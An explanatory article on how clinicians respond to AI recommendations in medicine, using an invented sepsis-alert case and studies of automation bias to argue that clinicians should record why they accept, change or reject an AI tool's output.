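# Documenting why a clinician accepts or rejects an AI recommendation

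## AI recommendations, clinicians' responses and the medical record

An AI recommendation in medicine is an AI tool's output that suggests a diagnosis, risk level, test, treatment or order for a particular patient. These tools are a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice. Some of this software follows fixed rules written by people, and some uses machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in the records of past patients. In both cases, a clinician decides what to do with the output. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal body, describes clinicians as moving from decision-maker to reviewer. In its description, they accept, reject or revise what the software produces and act as its final filter. The medical record usually shows the treatment that followed, but it may not show what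 the software recommended or why the clinician did or did not follow it. That depends on the tool and on what the clinician writes.

### One alert on one ward

In an invented example, a 68-year-old woman is on a general medical ward with a flare of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. She takes steroid tablets and inhales albuterol, a drug that opens the airways, every few hours. On her second afternoon, a nurse enters a heart rate of 112, and the laboratory reports a raised white cell count and raised lactate, a blood chemical that often increases in severe illness. Her hospital uses software to monitor patients for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Medical Device Network, a trade news site, reports that sepsis is the leading cause of death in American hospitals.

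The Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, cleared in April 2026, shows how such software would handle her. According to the public summary in FDA (2026), the program uses 115 items from the electronic record, including past illnesses, the complaint that brought the patient in, laboratory results, vital signs, drugs and procedures. It makes a new prediction within an hour of new data. If the result crosses a threshold, the words "Sepsis Risk High" appear in the patient's record; otherwise, no flag appears. A clinician who opens the flag sees a summary of the factors that may have contributed to it.

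The resident on duty opens it and finds the heart rate, white cell count and lactate. All three could have another explanation, because steroids raise the white cell count and albuterol can raise the heart rate and lactate. She examines the patient, finds no fever or new sign of infection, and enters orders for blood cultures and a second lactate in three hours. (An order is an instruction in the record to start a test, drug or procedure.) She holds off on antibiotics. The second lactate is lower, and she writes a progress note at the end of her shift.

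This sequence does not guarantee that the flag is recorded in the note. The orders may look the same as those for a patient the software did not flag, and the resident chooses what to write in the note. If she writes only that the lactate is improving, the physician who takes over in the morning cannot learn from the note that the software flagged possible sepsis, or that she considered antibiotics and decided to wait.

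Her doubts about the flag are consistent with the device's validation results. The study covered 7,732 hospital encounters (emergency visits or admissions), of which 233 (about 3%) involved sepsis. The software flagged 185 of those 233 (79.4%) within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis and raised no flag in 6,715 of the other 7,499 (89.5%). Because so many more encounters did not involve sepsis, the 784 false alarms still outnumbered the 185 correct detections by about four to one. One encounter can also set off several flags, and only 221 of 1,895 individual flags were correct. This gives a positive predictive value (the share of positive outputs that are correct in a given group of patients) of 11.7%. A physician who rejects one of these flags will usually be right but will occasionally miss a case of sepsis. The device's indications rule out using the flag as the sole basis for a decision,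 and the company has not validated it in children, maternity patients or people who had surgery in the past 90 minutes.

A tool with many false alarms may still help patients. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint, examined a different sepsis model, from the record-system vendor Epic, after one health system made its output visible to clinicians. Inpatient mortality was 1.21%, compared with the 1.82% that the researchers' statistical models predicted without the tool. The study compared one period with an earlier one, so other changes in care may explain part of the difference.

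### Kinds of recommendation and the traces they leave

Alerts and risk scores like the sepsis flag are routine in American hospitals. ASTP (2025), a data brief from the federal office for health technology, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records in 2024. Because these outputs are produced inside the record system, it can store each score, along with the patient and the time, without any effort from the clinician.

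Software that reads medical images marks a suspicious area, such as a possible lung cancer on a chest X-ray, or moves an urgent scan up the radiologist's queue. The imaging system may save the mark with the image, but it may record a change in queue order only in its own files, where the ward team is unlikely to look.

A treatment suggestion names a drug, a dose or a next step. With a pre-filled order, the software has also completed the order form and selected the order, so the clinician can agree in a click or two. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert that did both in 15 primary care clinics. It ran on fixed rules and appeared when a patient with chronic kidney disease had uncontrolled blood pressure. For some patients it recommended starting lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, at 5 mg, with the drug and a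 blood test already selected. Pre-filled orders leave the fullest trace. In the clinics' data warehouse, prescriptions that physicians placed from within the alert carried a label showing their origin.

Chatbot answers usually leave nothing in the chart. Physicians type their questions into a separate website or phone app, and the exchange enters the patient's record only if they write it down, though the company that runs the service may keep the question. *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), a nonprofit professional body, describes the result as a parallel layer of decision-making beside the formal clinical systems. It reports that some clinicians use consumer tools that their institutions have not validated and do not oversee.

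Newer systems blur these categories by producing several recommendations in a row, such as a diagnosis, then tests to confirm it, then a plan. DiMe warns that an early error can carry through the whole sequence and produce a plan that is internally consistent but clinically wrong. A physician who signs the last step has in effect accepted the earlier ones, perhaps without having looked at them, and a record of the final order alone will not show where the reasoning went wrong.

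### How many clinicians use these tools

Estimates of how many physicians use AI in 2026 vary with the survey question. The American Medical Association (AMA)'s *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians in January and February. Of those who answered the question on AI applications, 72% used at least one of the 17 listed in their practice, and another 9% did not know which ones their practice offered. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, adds the two groups together and reports that 81% of physicians use AI. According to TechTarget's *Survey*, Doximity, an online network for health professionals, found 63% use among its own physician members in January 2026, up from 47% the previous April.

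Much of this use has little to do with recommendations. In the AMA survey, 39% of physicians used AI to summarize research and standards of care, and 30% used it to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. These categories overlap, though, because a research summary becomes a recommendation once the physician asks about a specific patient.

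Usage data from OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinicians' questions, suggest that clinicians often consult AI tools that leave no record in the chart. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, which found that the platform's monthly active users in the United States rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of queries and diagnosis for 13.9%. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that about 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics, so clinicians often consult the tool where they have less expertise to check its answers. OpenEvidence supplied the data, and three of the study's co-authors work there, but counts of actual queries are still firmer evidence of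 use than survey answers.

### Four responses, and silence

A clinician can respond to a recommendation in four ways.

| Response | What the clinician does | Example with the sepsis flag |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Acts on the recommendation as given | Treats the patient as high risk: cultures, antibiotics, close observation |
| Change | Alters the recommendation before acting | Treats the risk as moderate: more frequent observations, no antibiotics |
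| Rejection | Decides against it | Attributes the readings to albuterol and steroids and continues as before |
| Deferral | Postpones the response until more information is available | Repeats the lactate and decides when the result is back |

The resident deferred the decision, then rejected the recommendation. A deviation is either a change to a recommendation or a rejection of it. An override is a rejection that the clinician enters in the software, usually by dismissing an alert or a proposed order.

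*SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) simulated psychologists reviewing AI ratings of depression and post-traumatic stress, and allowed three actions: accept, override upward or downward, and defer. Those actions suit a rating on a scale, which can only be changed to a higher or lower number. A prescription can change in drug, dose, timing or duration, so changing a recommendation needs its own category.

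The buttons on a screen seldom match what the clinician has decided. Samal and colleagues studied a blood pressure alert that blocked the physician's work until he or she accepted it, deferred it or gave a reason for overriding it. Of the 1,243 times the alert appeared, physicians overrode it 742 times (59.6%) and deferred it 182 times (14.6%). However, 650 of the overrides (88%) were closer to deferrals, because the physician chose the reason "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" (283), "will review chart" (188) or "will discuss with patient" (179). In 11 more, the physician planned to order a different dose, which modifies the recommendation. A few physicians typed comments such as "done" or "already discussed" and evidently agreed with the advice they were overriding.

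Acceptances were no easier to interpret. Clicking "accept" moved the proposed orders into a shopping cart, where the physician still had to sign them, and most went unsigned. Physicians signed about a third of the orders to start an ACE inhibitor (the class of drug that includes lisinopril) and 12% of the orders to adjust one. In four cases a physician apparently signed a drug order by mistake. One of those patients noticed losartan, another blood pressure drug, on a visit summary and wrote in to say they had never taken it. Physicians who saw the alert placed matching orders more often than colleagues who did not (49.9% against 34.6%), so some probably dismissed the alert and then followed its advice elsewhere in the record.

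That alert required an answer. Where software lets the clinician continue without one, the record may show only when a flag appeared. If the resident had not responded to the sepsis flag, she might have agreed with it and started treatment through her usual order screen, chosen closer observation, judged the flag wrong, or decided to wait for the next lactate. She might also not have seen it, or have stopped looking at such flags; many medical trainees find existing sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful, according to *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, a 2026 study. An antibiotic order half an hour later would not show whether the flag had influenced her, because she could have reached the same conclusion at the bedside.

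### The clinical note and the audit log

Two parts of the medical record help show what an AI tool recommended and how the clinician responded: the clinical note, which the clinician writes and signs, and the audit log, in which the software automatically records what it displayed, who acted on it and when.

For the woman on the ward, the log might show that the flag appeared at 2:10 p.m., that the resident opened it at 2:22 and closed it at 2:23, and that the resident ordered the lactate at 2:41. The log is good evidence, independent of the resident's memory, that she had the flag on her screen before she placed the order, but it is poor evidence of what she was thinking. She may have spent only a minute on the flag because she had just left the bedside and knew the answer, or because she dismissed it unread. A quick acceptance is equally ambiguous. It may reflect automation bias, the tendency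 to follow automated advice without looking for contrary evidence, or the clinician may have already reached the same view.

A log can record a decision in detail without recording the reason for it. In the simulation by Cenacchi and colleagues, each log entry holds the case number, the AI's ratings and risk score, the action, the final ratings and risk score, and the time. An auditor could use these fields to work out exactly how far each decision departed from the AI's output, but no field holds a reason. Free-text boxes in alerts let clinicians give one, but the comments vary in usefulness. Those that Samal and colleagues collected included "angioedema to ACE!", which records a dangerous past reaction, and "x", which gives no reason.

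A note can record the clinician's rationale, which the log lacks. For example, "Flag reviewed; tachycardia and lactate likely due to albuterol, no source of infection on exam, repeat lactate at 5:40" links the recommendation to facts about the patient and to the action. But the note is the clinician's own account, often written hours later, when she may already know how the patient fared. She can leave things out, misremember the order of events, or paste in a stock phrase. Even a sincere note may make her reasoning seem tidier than it was at the bedside. The log can be used to partly check her account, since it can show whether she opened the flag before or after she acted, but it can't show whether the reason she wrote down is the one she acted on.

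### Notes that AI writes

Ambient documentation tools use AI to listen to a visit and draft the clinical note, which the clinician then corrects and signs. Unlike a recommendation, which the clinician must decide whether to act on, a draft note mainly has to be checked for accuracy, such as whether the patient said what is recorded and whether the physician examined the abdomen. In *Using health AI in the exam room*, an article for the AMA, Berg reports the view of Jennifer Bryan, a family physician in Mississippi, that the physician who signs a note bears full responsibility for it. Bryan urges physicians to read each draft, question any diagnosis they do not recognize, and insist on clear labels for text that AI produced.

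If software drafts a note containing a diagnosis or billing code that the physician never mentioned, that addition is a recommendation, and the physician accepts it by signing the note. Software may also draft the rationale for a decision. A sentence explaining why a physician withheld antibiotics is valuable because it comes from the person who made that decision. If a program composed the sentence from the transcript and the physician signed it along with twenty others at the end of the day, it may be accurate, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone weighed the decision.

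## How automation bias turns recommendations into unexamined orders

Automation bias means either failing to look for evidence against automated advice or following the advice despite such evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies on AI and diagnosis, recounts that researchers first described the bias in aviation and later in clinical decision support. The term refers to how a clinician reached a decision, so a physician who signs a recommendation without reading it shows the bias even if the recommendation was right.

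### From output to order

Clinicians traditionally start with the patient's history and examination and work toward a conclusion, but an alert gives them a conclusion first. In The Hospitalist's *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, Patel, a hospital physician in Illinois, describes opening a chart and seeing a banner for high sepsis risk before reading the history or examining the patient. Patel noticed that the question had changed from what was wrong with the patient to why the alert had appeared.

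The alert acts as an anchor, a first estimate that pulls later judgments toward it. In the invented sepsis case, a physician who starts from the flag will probably search the chart for signs of infection, and the three abnormal readings seem like initial evidence of it. A physician who sees the patient first finds a woman with no fever who is inhaling albuterol every few hours, and may interpret the same lactate quite differently.

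Once a plausible answer is on the screen, searching further takes effort and seems unlikely to help much. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on chatbots in infectious disease medicine, cites Skitka and colleagues' argument that automated cues make people less likely to seek other diagnostic information or to think hard about the information they have.

The interface makes it easier to agree than to disagree. A physician can accept a pre-filled order in a click or two, while rejecting it may mean closing the form, finding another order and typing a reason. Patel describes a subtle pressure to justify doing nothing, which fear of a lawsuit can increase. Patel has also seen physicians start antibiotics because of an alert when the patient's condition did not clearly point to infection. However, a click does not always lead to treatment, and many orders from the blood pressure alert went unsigned.

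In interviews for *Nothing works without the doctor*, some physicians started from a system's recommendation, but a large proportion preferred to finish their own assessment first and then use the output to question their own conclusions.

A physician can also influence a chatbot's answer, because the question may contain the physician's own theory. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) examined this effect. If the resident asks a chatbot whether albuterol could explain the lactate, a "yes" may partly reflect her suggestion, so she should not count it as an independent second opinion.

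### Wrong advice and missing alerts

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice, for example by giving antibiotics to a patient whose lactate is high because of albuterol. In an error of omission, the clinician misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. The sepsis device described earlier missed about one in five encounters with sepsis, so clinicians who rely on it could make errors of omission.

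A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described by Sánchez, measured errors of commission, in which clinicians follow wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they got most of the misleading cases wrong. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists are susceptible to automation bias, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in practice, because tools in clinical use err far less often than 12 times in 40.

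In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so labeling advice "AI-generated" may not do much to stop physicians from deferring to it.

There is less evidence on omission. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers detected a median of 71% of cancers without AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Omissions are also harder to find afterward because the audit log contains no alert that the clinician accepted or dismissed.

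Clinicians see a tool's output one patient at a time, so they may not notice that it often misses cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospitalizations, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

Another 2023 study, by Jabbour and colleagues, gave clinicians written cases with predictions from a systematically biased model. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the clinicians' accuracy fell below baseline to 61.7%. When the predictions came with explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggested that clinicians may be unable to act as a failsafe against flawed AI.

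### Learning from patients' results

Wrong advice would do less damage if physicians discovered over time that it was wrong. On a ward, a physician might notice that patients' outcomes do not fit the predictions. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labeled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the labels had no bearing on recovery. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's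 effectiveness in each labeled group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: average effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

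In the first experiment, physicians withheld a useful drug from 44% of the patients with the unfavorable label. Neither their general attitude toward AI nor their view of this system's reliability significantly affected how they treated patients. In the second experiment, physicians concluded that a worthless drug worked fairly well, especially in the patients for whom the AI had recommended it.

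The treatment rates may partly explain why the physicians did not learn. To judge whether a drug works, a physician has to see how patients do without it. On average, the physicians left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated in the first experiment and six or seven in the second. Because they followed the label, they saw many treated patients recover but had few untreated patients for comparison, which could have shown them that the label was wrong.

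These physicians knew only what the experiment showed them about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the label may therefore have been reasonable. They argue that this lack of information is a weaker excuse for the effectiveness ratings, which the physicians could have based on the recoveries they saw.

Physicians do better when they can draw on their own knowledge. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult sepsis cases adapted from real patients. The physicians chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and five specialists had rated every option in advance. The AI was weak on these cases. A physician who always followed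 its single recommended treatment would have chosen a top-rated option 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose a top-rated option 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The same experiment also found signs of automation bias. Physicians chose the AI's exact plan in 26.8% of decisions when they could see it and 8.0% when they could not, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. But when the advice was poor, many physicians moved to a neighboring plan, for instance by keeping the recommended fluids and changing the vasopressor. These plans were much more likely to be top-rated than plans further from the advice. One participant wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient." Sivaraman and colleagues therefore want researchers to stop classifying advice simply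 as followed or not followed, since that would hide the physicians' most useful response, which was to adjust the advice.

Physicians who saw a list of options to avoid chose a top-rated treatment only 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw one recommendation. Some physicians who saw several options to consider found the conflicting suggestions confusing. These results surprised the researchers, who had also expected less directive advice to protect independent judgment.

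### Training in AI literacy

Hospitals often respond to the risk of automation bias by training staff. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol for a randomized trial testing whether trained physicians still follow a chatbot's mistakes. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what chatbots can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary medical references. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

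*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Both groups received sound advice on three of the six cases, so the flawed advice probably did more harm on the other three than these averages show. Consulting the chatbot was optional. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups did so.

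As Sánchez points out, every participant in the trial had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial therefore cannot show that training is useless, but it does show that a hospital cannot treat a completed course as proof that its physicians will catch errors.

A course also takes place long before the decision, so a prompt at the moment of decision, such as a request for a reason or a warning about a particular answer, might work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a warning with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from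 three other AI models. The second group scored significantly higher. However, if those three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT-5.1, the physician will see a green light for a wrong answer.

### Explanations, and who goes first

Many AI tools explain their outputs so that clinicians can judge them. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested whether this helps. In the study, 153 primary care physicians each viewed 12 photographs of skin conditions and were asked for up to three possible diagnoses, with and without AI. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Some physicians saw only its prediction and confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the image, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from a chatbot model.

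The task was hard enough that, without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. AI support raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a gain of 25.8% with the bare prediction and 17.7% with the written explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever form of explanation they saw.

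Members of the public reacted very differently when 623 of them did the simpler task of telling melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. Written explanations raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong, a larger swing than with any other format.

The physicians may have been less resistant to wrong advice than they appeared. They were so seldom right without AI that they had little accuracy to lose, and replacing one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have changed their score. A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence that expertise protects against wrong advice. More of the students than of the physicians were fully deferential, which Xu and colleagues defined as being right only when the AI was right. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact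 of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, likewise found that misleading explanations reduced the accuracy of 111 novice medical students, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

Written explanations did help physicians in the skin study in one way, by bringing their confidence closer to their accuracy. This matters to whoever reads the note later, because a physician who knows when to be unsure can say so in it.

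The researchers also varied whether participants gave their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's. Final accuracy was about the same overall, but participants who saw the AI's diagnosis first did worse when it was wrong. With written explanations, seeing the AI's diagnosis first also raised the share of fully deferential physicians by 19 percentage points. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu told Zewe that physicians resist bad explanations because a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it. This may help explain the effect of order, since a physician who sees the AI's answer first may have no diagnosis to check it against.

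### Better detection with AI support

Ignoring AI recommendations is also unsafe. Brodkin, a hospital physician replying to Patel in The Hospitalist, points out that physicians also anchor on their own first ideas and stop looking too early. An alert can make them think again. A physician who rejected every flag from the sepsis device would usually be right, but would also dismiss every correct warning.

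The strongest evidence of benefit comes from cancer screening. The MASAI trial randomized 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening program to standard reading by two radiologists or reading with AI support. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading work. Cancers surfaced before the next screening in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, so there was no sign that radiologists with AI support missed more cancers while finding others. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

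In two trials, software that marks suspicious tissue on colonoscopy video helped doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in more patients. The share of patients with a detected adenoma rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial of 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in a trial of 1,058. Most of the additional adenomas in the first trial were small, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients developed cancer.

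Sánchez suggests that these tools help because their output is easy to check. The software marks a spot, and the doctor looks at it. A chatbot offers a finished diagnosis, which may take as much thought to check as to reach independently. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the results of Dratsch and colleagues, because the radiologists in that study received a finished rating instead of a place to look.

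Newer chatbots have also improved physicians' performance on broader questions. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a randomized study in which 101 American physicians worked on cases from real requests for specialist advice. They did better with GPT-5.4, or with any tool they chose, than with conventional resources alone. Physicians who did not use the AI available to them scored lower than those who did, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. In a study of nine primary care physicians, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) found that reviewing AI recommendations raised their adherence to evidence-based practice to 70.0% and led to very few harmful changes. The physicians adopted only some of the suggestions and relied on the AI most for hospital and specialist cases outside their usual work.

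### Dismissing correct advice

Clinicians can also err by rejecting a correct recommendation. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. Sánchez reports that the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that some physicians wrote poor prompts, held on to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial did not test these explanations.

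Later results are more encouraging. According to the review *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians in a 2025 trial scored higher on patient-care tasks with GPT-4 but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians improved whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. Neither trial showed that a physician with AI reliably does better than AI alone.

Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for the tendency to distrust and override algorithms. Medical Economics, a magazine for physicians, reported in August 2026 that about 75% of studies on the topic have found this tendency, even when people know the algorithm is more accurate. The magazine also reported that it is strongest among highly trained experts. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of a *JAMA* article, raises the possibility that a physician's supervision sometimes makes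 the result less accurate.

*Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* found 18 studies in which most respondents (64% to 86%) said that physicians who disagreed with an AI recommendation would rely on their own judgment or consult a senior colleague. Yet many of the radiologists in the mammography experiment followed suggestions that contradicted the image. The same physician may accept a plausible dose for an unfamiliar drug without checking it and, an hour later, dismiss a correct warning about a diagnosis already made. A physician's acceptance rate does not separate good judgment from bad, because it does not show which recommendations should have been accepted.

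### From written cases to ordinary practice

Most of these experiments used vignettes, short written cases that a physician solves on a screen. Vignettes let researchers decide when the AI is wrong, which nobody could ethically do with real patients. They also remove much of what might catch an error in a hospital, such as a nurse questioning an order, a pharmacist calling about a dose, or a second lactate coming back lower. *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study of physicians' responses to advice, acknowledges that a web-based test cannot fully capture the risk of a real decision or the back-and-forth with colleagues. On the other hand, a physician solving vignettes does not have a pager going off or fifteen other patients waiting.

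The frequency of errors in vignettes is another problem. When a tool is wrong in half the cases, a physician may become suspicious and start checking everything. If it is wrong once in fifty, the physician has many more chances to get used to it being right. Vignettes with frequent errors may therefore overstate the total harm from automation bias and understate how easily a rare error gets through.

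Evidence from practice is sparse and mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The software was older, but the study shows errors affecting patients' actual treatment, which studies using vignettes cannot do.

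Long-term use of AI may also weaken the skills a clinician needs to catch an error. At four Polish endoscopy centers, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their centers introduced it. Sánchez reports that the share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The comparison covered only the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced, and a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

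*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 randomized trial with real patients, found no sign of automation bias. The researchers compared the notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA with the notes of those who did not. A classification program could tell the two sets of notes apart barely better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They took this as strong evidence that the physicians had not simply copied the chatbot's assessments. However, they looked for systematic differences across many notes, so they might have missed a few cases in which a physician accepted a wrong suggestion.

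## Why a recommendation needs a stated reason, and whether giving one helps

An antibiotic order looks the same to the pharmacist whether the physician weighed the sepsis flag or clicked through it. That is a practical reason to want her rationale in writing. Whether she ought to give one is a separate question. The argument that she should has four premises:

1. An AI recommendation rests on the data the tool received and on the patients on whom its developers trained and tested it.
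2. A clinical decision commits an answerable person to an action for one patient.
3. To get from the recommendation to the decision, someone has to judge that the output applies to this patient.
4. Other people can check that the clinician made this judgment only if she states her reason.

The conclusion is that a clinician should state why they follow, change or reject a recommendation. This is a claim about how people ought to make decisions. In record systems, a signed order takes effect even without a stated reason, and the nurse still gives the drug.

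*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that shows why a recommendation needs a stated reason. Researchers at Mount Sinai hospital built a model that used X-rays to distinguish high-risk from lower-risk patients, and it did so very well. Outside Mount Sinai, its performance fell sharply. The model had learned to recognize the X-ray machine that the hospital used for its high-risk intensive care patients, and nothing clinically relevant. A physician at another hospital would have seen the same kind of output, with no sign that it was no longer informative.

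The second premise matches what patients and physicians expect. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a 2026 study, patients consistently wanted a clearly identifiable human decision-maker. Physicians agreed that they remain accountable, even though they do not fully control how AI systems are built or how they work.

In the invented sepsis case, the flag means roughly that the patient's data resemble those of past patients who had sepsis. The resident has to decide whether the resemblance points to infection in a woman who takes steroids and inhales albuterol every few hours, and this is the judgment in the third premise. The fourth premise is easier to dispute, because a colleague can check the resident's decision in other ways. He can examine the patient or wait for the blood cultures, and he will then know whether the resident was right,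 but not whether she considered the albuterol or was lucky.

### Tools that are more accurate than the clinician

If a tool is right more often than the physicians who use it, asking them to justify following it seems like a waste of time. Asking them to judge whether it applies may even do harm, since some will talk themselves out of correct advice. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who were using it, so this worry is realistic.

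In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) concludes that under English law a doctor is not negligent merely for declining to defer to a machine that outperforms the average physician. In Berz's view, a doctor's obligations depend on what a human decision-maker can reasonably grasp and act on in the circumstances. A tool's accuracy is an average over many patients, so it can hide systematic errors in minority groups. Berz notes that many models do poorly with atypical patients, such as those with abnormal vital signs. The physician at the bedside is often the only person who can notice that a patient is atypical.

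Berz also cites a Max Planck study of more than 40,000 diagnoses across 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups of AI models were more accurate than 85% of the doctors, but groups that combined humans and AI did significantly better than either alone, because humans and AI made different errors. A hospital gets that benefit only if its physicians form their own judgments, since a physician who copies the tool's answer also copies its errors.

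The objection still has some force. Berz accepts that a duty to rely on AI can arise where an institution has endorsed a tool and given doctors enough information to use it with judgment. If a hospital has tested the sepsis software on its own patients, a physician who follows the flag does not need to justify the software again. A note such as "High-risk flag, no exclusions apply, treating per protocol" would be enough. This short note shows that somebody checked the exclusions, which the software's overall accuracy cannot show.

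### Opaque models and disagreement

Many machine-learning models are black boxes: people cannot readily trace how the inputs led to the output. A clinician who does not know why the tool flagged her patient may seem to have nothing to explain. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a 2025 review, reports the argument that it is unclear how much weight an algorithm's suggestion deserves, because the algorithm cannot justify it as a physician could. When two equally experienced physicians disagree, each can explain their reasoning and may find the other's errors and blind spots.

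However, the argument for stated reasons only requires the clinician to say why she thinks the output does or does not fit her patient, not to explain the model. Amann and colleagues distinguish two levels of explanation. The first shows how a system reaches its conclusions in general, for example by ranking the inputs that matter most. The second shows which inputs mattered for one prediction. Both can help the resident, but "no source of infection on exam" is a fact about the patient, and the resident could give that reason even if the model were a complete black box.

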